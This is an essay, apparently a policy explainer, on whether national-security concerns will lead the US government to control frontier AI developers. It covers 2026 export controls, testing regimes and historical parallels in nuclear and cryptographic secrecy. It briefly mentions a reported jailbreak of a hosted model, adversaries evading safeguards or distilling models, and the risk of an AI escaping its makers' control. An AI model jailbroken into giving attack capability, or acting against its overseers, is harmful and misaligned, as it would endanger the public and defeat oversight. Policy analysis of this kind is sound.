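# Will national security drive the US government to intervene in frontier AI?

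## What counts as national-security intervention in frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the American ones, and for most of the technology's history they decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. The strongest models have since become useful for attacks. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a few organisations in June 2026, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials in Washington fear what hostile states, criminal gangs or terrorist groups would do with such abilities. The question is whether that fear will lead the federal government to control frontier models.

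The likelihood of intervention depends on what counts as intervention. Someone who counts a government test before launch can say it has already happened, while someone who has a state-run laboratory in mind can accept the same facts and say it has not. A workable definition is federal action that changes which frontier models American developers build, who may use them or when they come out. That definition is still broad, so it helps to distinguish degrees of intervention.

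### Six levels of intervention

1. Voluntary testing. A developer lets the government examine a model and keeps the decision about release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of this kind in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported, following Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.
2. Informal requests to delay or limit a release. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved organisations first, according to press reports that the law firm HSF Kramer collected, and OpenAI did so.
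3. A binding order against one model or company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company at once and without a public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes its reach: every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and its public sibling, Fable 5, for everyone.
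4. Standing approval for a class of models. No model above some threshold goes out until an agency agrees. The example has to be a proposal: Mayer Brown suggest that Commerce could publish the technical features that worry it and place every model that has them under export control.
5. Control of research or of laboratory security. The government decides which experiments a developer may run, or how it must guard its models and staff. A draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee names advanced AI systems' inner workings and the "core insights" behind them among the things at risk from nation-states. A federal security standard that every laboratory had to meet would be a level 5 measure.
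6. Government direction or ownership. Here the example is hypothetical: the government buys a controlling share in a developer, or tells it what to train and for whom.

The scale measures how much choice a company keeps, not how much the public notices. The June letter, at level 3, took two products away from customers worldwide, while a government shareholding might leave every product on sale. A government can use the levels in any order. Requests at level 2 can also become something close to level 4 without any new rule, if companies come to believe that ignoring a request will bring an order. This is usually called de facto licensing, meaning that companies do not release a model without approval even though no law requires it.

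### Three propositions

The question splits into three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that intervention has already occurred at some level, that it will outlast the present officials and their disputes, and that it will rise to levels 4 to 6.

The examples above nearly settle the first question, since testing, requests and a binding order have all happened. It is still unclear how far security was the reason for them.

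It is harder to show that an intervention will last. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) placed the June letter in an "ad hoc regulatory regime", and ad hoc arrangements can end when the people who made them leave. Executive orders can end that way too, as when President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. But in June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had rescinded. An administration that came in against this kind of oversight had rebuilt part of it within a year and a half. One reversal is thin evidence that intervention will last, but it is what one would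 expect if the pressure came more from the technology than from the officials.

On the third proposition, the order's text is evidence against escalation. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its section on frontier models ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only that section, and ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

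### Four routes to an adversary

What the government can usefully control depends on how an enemy would get a model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back without receiving the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies some of the stronger model's ability without using its weights.

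An adversary can gain access to frontier AI capabilities by four routes. It can steal a model's weights, by hacking or through an insider, and then run the model without a company monitoring its use. It can sign up for hosted access, perhaps under a false name, and try to get around the model's safeguards with prompts (a jailbreak). It can collect enough answers from a hosted model to train a copy on them (distillation). Or it can wait for somebody to publish the weights of a model of similar strength. The fourth route does not depend on American companies. NIST, the US government's standards institute, recorded that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it released in August 2026.

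A measure that closes one of these routes can leave the others open. The June letter dealt with hosted access, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Holding back a release also makes distillation harder, since outsiders can't collect the model's answers, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are already stored in a data centre. Security measures protect the weights but don't restrict paying customers. So far the federal government has addressed theft by helping industry. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, tells defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. Government review can also add a risk, since, as the Congressional Research Service warns, gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers another target.

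Open release of model weights is hard for the government to control. It cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and its orders to American companies do not bind Chinese ones. As openly released models become stronger, controls on American developers can keep fewer capabilities from an adversary.

### The agencies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on sensitive technology. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order against Anthropic and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

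The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The longer name in that title dates from autumn 2026, when Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change.

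The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the Commerce Department could have done this through public rulemaking, and expected the process to run as a classified intelligence function.

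The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president on cybersecurity from inside the White House. He also has a role in CAISI. In about April, the Commerce secretary invited him and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage it jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

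According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton heads the intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. Since October he has also led a federal task force on AI.

Intelligence and White House officials now do much of the work that a civilian testing centre once did, but that does not mean security motivates every decision they make. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026) reported that the members of Clayton's task force include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump also wants the task force to consult religious organisations and consumers, according to the same report.

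### Security and other motives

The security motive, in the narrow sense, is the fear that an adversary will gain a dangerous ability from an American model. Other motives can produce the same measures. Consumer protection concerns harm to a model's own users, such as a child who gets dangerous medical advice, even when no adversary is involved. Industrial policy aims to keep American companies ahead. Executive Order 14409 combines industrial policy with security in one sentence about its purposes, which include hardening computer systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Stolen weights are both a commercial loss and a security breach, so it is hard to tell from a measure against theft why officials adopted it.

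A separate fear is losing control of AI, where the system itself acts against the intentions of the people who run it. The Congressional Research Service sees federal policy moving away from this concern, which it calls AI safety, and towards AI security. The distinction matters for any forecast because fear of China gives the government a reason to want American models to advance quickly under tight security, while fear of the models themselves gives it a reason to slow their development, including in the US.

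Political retaliation is the hardest motive to rule out, because the only company to receive a binding order, Anthropic, was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits, and the two were in court over it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" and spoke of lost trust. When the controls ended, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce", which suggests a political dispute more than a technical problem. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit at issue. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, the order did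 little to restrict access to that capability.

Considerable evidence also suggests that officials had a real security concern. The letter cited a risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown, which thought the letter's worldwide scope unprecedented, still found a factual basis for that risk in the public record. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Within the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and spite towards Anthropic cannot explain that request, since OpenAI had no part in the Pentagon dispute. Most likely, a security worry made officials act and bad relations with Anthropic made them act harshly. Timing could also explain the difference in treatment, because Fable 5 was already in public use when the jailbreak report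 arrived and GPT-5.6 was not.

### Three hard cases

Export controls on advanced chips have a clear security motive, and they probably affect which frontier models Chinese companies can build. They fall outside the definition only because it is limited to American developers, whom the controls leave free to build and release what they like. That limit is worth keeping because the dispute is about whether Washington will control its own industry. Chip controls are still relevant as a source of tools that can be used on AI developers. The bureau had sent is-informed letters to the chipmaker Nvidia before Commerce sent one to Anthropic.

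Voluntary testing agreements are harder to classify. If a company would have released the same model to the same people on the same day without the test, then on a strict reading the test was not intervention. The argument for counting testing as the lowest level of intervention is that it puts officials in a position to do more. They see the model before the public does, and developers may give them versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Executive Order 14409 goes a little further by inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before even trusted partners receive it, which can delay a launch. Still, a forecast of "continued intervention" is nearly uninformative if testing alone would fulfil it.

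How voluntary the testing is depends on what happens to a company that declines. HSF Kramer doubts that it is voluntary in practice, given how soon the export order followed. The White House's testing framework might settle the question, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished it in August and did not publish it. The National Cyber Director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

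The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic as a supplier, which it imposed by designating the company a supply-chain risk, does not count as intervention. The designation is a national-security measure, but the government was acting as a customer and objected that Anthropic restricted the use of its models too much. Counting the ban would treat a dispute over what the American military may do with a model as evidence that the government fears what enemies might do with it. The ban would count if it cut Anthropic off from customers who do no business with the government.

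## Arguments for expecting federal control, and arguments against

People were predicting federal control before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. They gave reasons to expect control at levels 4 to 6, where the events of 2026 so far offer little evidence. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, though some of the arguments also hold for much less capable AI.

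### A government project by 2028

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked the idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He argued that superintelligence will decide wars, that private laboratories cannot keep it from China, and that officials will realise both in time and conclude that only a national project will be adequate.

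Aschenbrenner made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, and it lost 292 soldiers while killing at least 20,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much, because a vast workforce of AI scientists would complete decades of military invention in that time. He also expected the leading country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), such an advantage would require military capability to jump very fast, since rivals can match a gradual improvement, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. Nobody can check either condition today. But officials' belief in the military advantage would be enough for the forecast to come true, and some people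 close to Congress believed in it early on. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Aschenbrenner was probably right about laboratory security. In *Lock Down the Labs* he wrote that spies would want the model weights and the "algorithmic secrets", meaning the technical breakthroughs behind the models. He cited an unnamed security specialist who thought that, even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The specialist thought that only something like a government project would bring the odds below 10%. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker put most frontier laboratories at about level 2 or 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale. Level 5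 is for a laboratory that a state's hackers have made their priority target.

A government project might not fix weak security quickly. *Situational Awareness* says little about the hardware a national project would start with, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing components could carry Chinese sabotage tools into the project's data centres. Moving the supply chains to the US would take years. Weak security could also lead to a milder intervention than federal control, such as the help with defence that NSPM-11 orders, or a federal security standard at level 5 that leaves the companies in charge.

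Aschenbrenner argued that officials could react to AI as suddenly as they did to Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP in response. He thought the trigger could be a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese infiltration in the laboratories. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his essays with events up to 21 May 2026. It found that most of the technical predictions had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not: the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. Three weeks later, Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The letter fits the mood Aschenbrenner described, but it restricted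 who could use two products and left the laboratory in private hands. His dates run to 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the last one, from military importance to a national project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about spending, automation and military value, but denies that a government takeover follows from them. A state can buy weapons without running the factory. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he says the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but including that possibility makes his forecast easier to fulfil and less informative. Under an ordinary supply contract the government is only a customer, whereas he also expected the core researchers to move to a secure site and the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), which would be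 level 6. He goes that far because he thinks regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week, and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. These are reasons why the government *should* take over, and they support the forecast only if officials come to share them.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

A second proposal would leave the companies in place but still give Washington much to control. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a policy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

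The deterrence part is called MAIM, for "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state built superintelligence and kept control of it, other states would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage any such project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. Because every state knows this, none attempts one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state that carried out that threat would risk nuclear war.

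That objection exposes a tension in the strategy between nonproliferation and deterrence. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous models, and the chips that run them, away from terrorists and rogue states, which requires laboratories to have strong defences, but deterrence works best if rivals can still break in. Defences against theft and sabotage aren't identical, but an air-gapped data centre with vetted staff would have both.

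Competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the US and using AI in the armed forces, requires almost no control over developers. Nonproliferation requires guarding model weights, which suggests level 5. Deterrence probably does too, because if a private company's attempt to build superintelligence could provoke an attack on American soil, the government would want to know about the attempt and be able to stop it. None of the three requires the government to own AI companies.

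### The threshold argument

A simpler argument does not depend on superintelligence. Once a model lets its user attack power grids or banks, the government has to respond, whatever its politics. This explains fairly well why an administration hostile to AI regulation signed an order centered on a classified cyber threshold.

The argument is less useful for predicting how strong the response will be. A government may respond by repairing its own systems, in which case it will want defenders to have the model soon. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing use models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The paper also stresses that an attacker's skill and the software built around a model matter a great deal. If so, a model's test score is a poor guide to when infrastructure is in danger, and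 officials could set the threshold too high or too low. On this argument, testing and occasional orders are likely, and standing approval at level 4 is plausible if dangerous models keep arriving, since officials would tire of treating each one as an emergency, but there is no reason to expect a state laboratory.

### Lack of expertise, and controls that leak

The government may be unable to intervene in any of the ways forecast. It has few people who understand frontier models, and its testing centre had no permanent leader in November. Aschenbrenner himself expected officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". But incompetence delayed the atomic bomb project without preventing it. Aschenbrenner recalled that after Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and that the full effort began in December 1941.

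A shortage of experts also affects some levels more than others. Standing approval at level 4 requires staff who can judge one model after another, and control of research requires even more, while a ban requires only a letter. An agency that cannot tell a serious flaw from a trivial one may therefore use the bluntest measure it has, so that low competence makes well-designed control less likely and sudden orders more likely.

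The strength of the objection about leaks depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. RUSI finds that openly released models have come much closer to the frontier on cyber tests, although the best closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation work. It adds that restrictions push foreign customers towards Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen, with rising costs and secret methods leaving open models a couple of years behind, but in 2026 they are months behind.

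A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software before attackers get the same tools. The strength of the objection also depends on how the rivals caught up. Controls on American companies achieve little if rivals relied on their own research, but if they copied American models or stole American methods, that is a reason to guard the laboratories more closely.

### The Manhattan Trap

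Katzke and Futerman object to a government project because they think it would cause the dangers it is meant to prevent. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. The case for racing depends on these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply dangers of war, loss of control and domestic tyranny.

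The danger of war comes from a dilemma. If China can spy on the American project, it can steal the research and keep pace, so the project gains the US nothing. If security is good enough to prevent that, China may attack the data centres while it still can. The US escapes this dilemma in only three cases. China might not have realised what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The US could hide the project, but that is hard with such large data centres. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

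By the racers' own reasoning, losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, since an AI able to overpower the world's armies could overpower its makers too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the sudden jump in ability that gives a decisive advantage leaves very little time to develop methods of control. Even if control succeeded, whoever ran the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the country had over its enemies. Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will run it, and that an elected government with courts and a chain of command is safer than a company's chief executive. His reply addresses people who want private companies to build superintelligence, but not Katzke and Futerman, who want nobody to build it for now.

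But can a state afford to hold back when its rival might not? Katzke and Futerman think so, and they explain why with a small game. These are the payoffs to one state, using their illustrative numbers:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each state prefers to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose holding back yields a payoff of 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing yields 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. Holding back is then better on average whenever a state thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible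 because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. Someone who believes, like Aschenbrenner, that a comfortable American lead would keep the free world safe will set that value above 10. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of trust helps. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" for roughly this reason. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. But no model can determine the value of racing alone, because it depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built.

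*The Manhattan Trap* is more convincing as a warning against a state-run race to superintelligence than as a forecast that the US will avoid one. Governments have started dangerous projects before, and the danger makes this one less likely only if officials see it as clearly as Katzke and Futerman assume. Their alternative would also require a lot of federal power, because the US government could not promise China that no American company would build superintelligence unless it could stop one that tried. The paper therefore argues against a state-run race at level 6 and, in effect, for control of research at level 5.

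### How an issue becomes a security threat

So far the arguments have taken the threat as given and asked what a government would do about it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how something comes to count as a security threat in the first place. Their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) set out securitization theory, which describes a sequence:

1. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that a threat exists.
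2. The speaker names something valuable whose survival is at stake, often the state itself.
3. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. It may be the public, the legislature or other officials.
4. If the audience accepts, the speaker can take exceptional measures, "outside the normal bounds of political procedure", in a phrase from the book that Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, quote.

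The declaration is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism but have never led governments to suspend civil rights.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 fits part of this sequence. The speaker held high office, and the measure was drastic and skipped the usual public rulemaking. According to RUSI, the justification referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", so the threatened object was the nation's security. But it is hard to identify an audience that had to be persuaded. Anthropic complied because it had to, and nobody asked Congress or the public to accept anything. The passages that RUSI quotes also don't claim that the country's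 survival was at stake, and the letters to Nvidia were precedents for the tool.

RUSI takes the letter, together with Executive Order 14409, as the clearest sign yet that frontier AI is being securitized. Under the original 1998 theory, the letter looks more like an attempt at securitization that its audience had not yet accepted. Baele and Thomson explain that later scholars argued routine practices, such as new databases and specialist institutions, can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic speech. This later version better fits the classified threshold and the secret testing framework, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, and Stritzel (2007) had already criticised the original as vague. The theory is useful here because it directs attention to who has accepted a measure. Officials can drop a measure that only they have accepted as easily as they imposed it,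 and Commerce dropped this one after 18 days. Control would last longer if Congress, the courts or voters accepted it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* was itself an attempt at securitization, and objects that its essays put national security far above other concerns. Much of the essays' persuasive force comes from the early dates they predict for superintelligence. Lawfare warned in a reply to Aschenbrenner that if superintelligence is only three years off, "national security powers can justify nearly anything", including the nationalisation of laboratories.

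### One premise about China, two conclusions

Opponents and supporters of federal control often agree that the US must stay ahead of China. Opponents argue that controls slow American companies down, while supporters argue that China will take whatever those companies fail to guard. Both can be true, so the dispute is about which would do more to erode the US lead.

Strict security can narrow the American lead over China if China would otherwise have copied little. Aschenbrenner argued that it would be better for American laboratories to advance at 90% of their speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and have China steal everything. That is plainly right if China would steal everything. But if strict security slows the laboratories by a tenth and stops all copying, it widens the lead only if China would otherwise have copied more than a tenth of their progress, and narrows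 it if China would have copied less. The calculation is similar for holding back a release, with distillation in place of theft.

Comparing how quickly Chinese developers match unreleased American models with how quickly they match publicly sold ones would help test the case for federal control. If they take much longer to match the unreleased models, copying from public access explains much of their progress, which strengthens the case for control. If they match both equally fast, they may be making the discoveries themselves, in which case controls would mostly slow American developers, or they may be stealing weights. Only counterintelligence evidence could show which.

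The US response to a confirmed Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights would show which version of the premise guides officials. They would punish China and leave American laboratories alone if they cared most about speed, but would impose security rules on the laboratories and accept the delay if they cared most about leaks.

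## How the US government treated earlier dangerous technologies

American officials have feared before that knowledge in private hands would help an enemy or cause a disaster. Nuclear physics raised that fear in the 1940s, cryptography (the science of making and breaking codes) in the 1970s, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in 2011. The government got a lasting secrecy law for nuclear physics, gave up most of its controls on cryptography, and is still tightening its rules on pathogens. The outcomes differed largely because of who owned the knowledge, who paid for it and who wanted to buy it. Cryptography is the closest of the three to frontier AI, because private researchers made the discoveries without access to secrets and the government had to look for a legal power to stop them.

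### Nuclear technology

Physicists imposed the first nuclear secrecy on themselves. German scientists discovered fission in late 1938, and in April 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing papers that might help Germany, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. Official secrecy followed in August 1942 with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Early in 1942, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists were no longer publishing in foreign journals, and guessed why. He wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project, which had a director by October.

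When the war ended, the government already owned the laboratories, patents and factories, so the dispute was over how much control to keep in peacetime. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the May-Johnson bill, which would have put nuclear policy under military oversight. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945 that emphasized private research and the free exchange of basic science.

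In January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee, which may have been leaning towards secrecy anyway, rewrote the bill. It changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline of that year on the blog Restricted Data, calls the provision "draconian". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than eight months after McMahon introduced his bill and less than a year after Hiroshima.

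The scientists had won a civilian commission but lost the argument over secrecy. The committee voted for control even though it knew that secrecy would not work for long. In its report to the Senate, it described the secrets as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover" and said that the protection grew weaker every day. Its vote is some evidence against the argument that officials won't restrict AI because restrictions are imperfect.

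Lawyers came to call Restricted Data "born classified." Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret, but nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified page. The government tested the idea in March 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It argued that a writer's original work could still be Restricted Data. To win, it had to file statements by weapons experts, including the Secretary of Defense, which confirmed that the article was broadly right. Another publication printed similar material that September and the case collapsed, so no higher court ever ruled on the principle. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked at a 1980 hearing whether the threat of the law was now more useful than the law itself,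 an Energy Department lawyer answered, "That may very well be true."

The government loosened its nuclear controls once companies could profit from the technology. By 1953 companies wanted to build reactors, and in February 1954 President Eisenhower told Congress that the 1946 rules were based on an American monopoly that no longer existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms see certain categories of Restricted Data if they accepted the commission's classification and security rules, but it left the definition of what was secret almost unchanged. This conditional access is closer to a level 5 security standard for AI laboratories than to nationalisation or a free market.

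### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers far more than nuclear physics. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order and withhold the patent, even if the inventor is a private person who has never worked for the government.

The House Committee on Government Operations counted 3,435 secrecy orders on patent applications in force in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. About 3,500 remained in 1980, including one on an application from 1940. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but they had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested.

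The act also shows how a temporary measure can last. Congress never settled whether inventions should be kept secret in peacetime. It tied the secrecy orders to the national emergency that Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, and let them run without review until six months after the emergency ended. Presidents left the emergency in place, so the orders continued until March 1979. Few people knew about the orders, so nobody had to defend them. For example, the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application stayed in force until 1975.

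But the act covers only inventions in patent applications, and only what is not yet public, a large gap that frustrated the National Security Agency in the 1970s. It doesn't reach a professor who publishes first, or a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets and never files, as AI laboratories often do.

### The NSA and the universities

Until the 1970s, the NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published public-key cryptography, a method that lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose account draws on interviews with both sides. A year later, three MIT researchers devised RSA, a practical public-key system, and received 7,000 requests after offering a technical report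 to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

The NSA had an early chance to spot the RSA encryption method. Ronald Rivest, one of its inventors, had a National Science Foundation grant, and the NSA had reviewed his application. The application was worded so generally that the reviewers missed the threat, as NSA historians admit in a declassified history. Government cryptologists had found the same technique five years earlier and were still keeping it secret. The history also records that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

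In April 1977, two officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had checked nearly two years earlier and found no such directive for research. The officials remarked that they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals but refused to give it any say over which ones to fund.

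In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote from his home address to an engineering society that was about to hold a conference on encryption. He warned that publishing the papers could break the arms export rules, which covered encryption devices as well as weapons. A Senate committee later accepted that Meyer had acted on his own, which is probably true of the letter. But the NSA's history shows that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion. Hellman, who was due to present at the conference, asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but added that it could not go to jail for him. Hellman read his two students' papers for them while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

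The government next turned to secrecy orders. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, learned in 1978 that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his own encryption device. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After a public outcry, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print. He had approved the engineers' order himself after his advisers disagreed, reasoning that when in doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security".

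Inman then asked an internal panel what to do, and it told him he could do nothing, seek a law, or find voluntary means. He appears to have tried the law first, with a draft along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. The agency's history describes that bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American commerce from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. No event had shown the danger of cryptography as Hiroshima had shown that of nuclear weapons, and nobody outside the agency could see the harm.

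A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It instead proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, but would not have to take the agency's advice. Davida dissented, fearing that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

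By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, both of which the authors had settled with the agency. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the scheme had failed and called for legislation. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, would slip past. Davida's fear didn't come true, and the scheme fell apart after about ten years because uses for cryptography grew so fast.

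Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work because it used the same techniques, and few of the papers were a problem. AI research as a whole is far too large for such an arrangement. Frontier models are a closer match, since only a handful of American companies make them and each releases a few a year. So voluntary review of models before release is more workable than voluntary review of AI papers, provided that the reviewers are as competent as the NSA was. According to The New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to pause their cryptography research.

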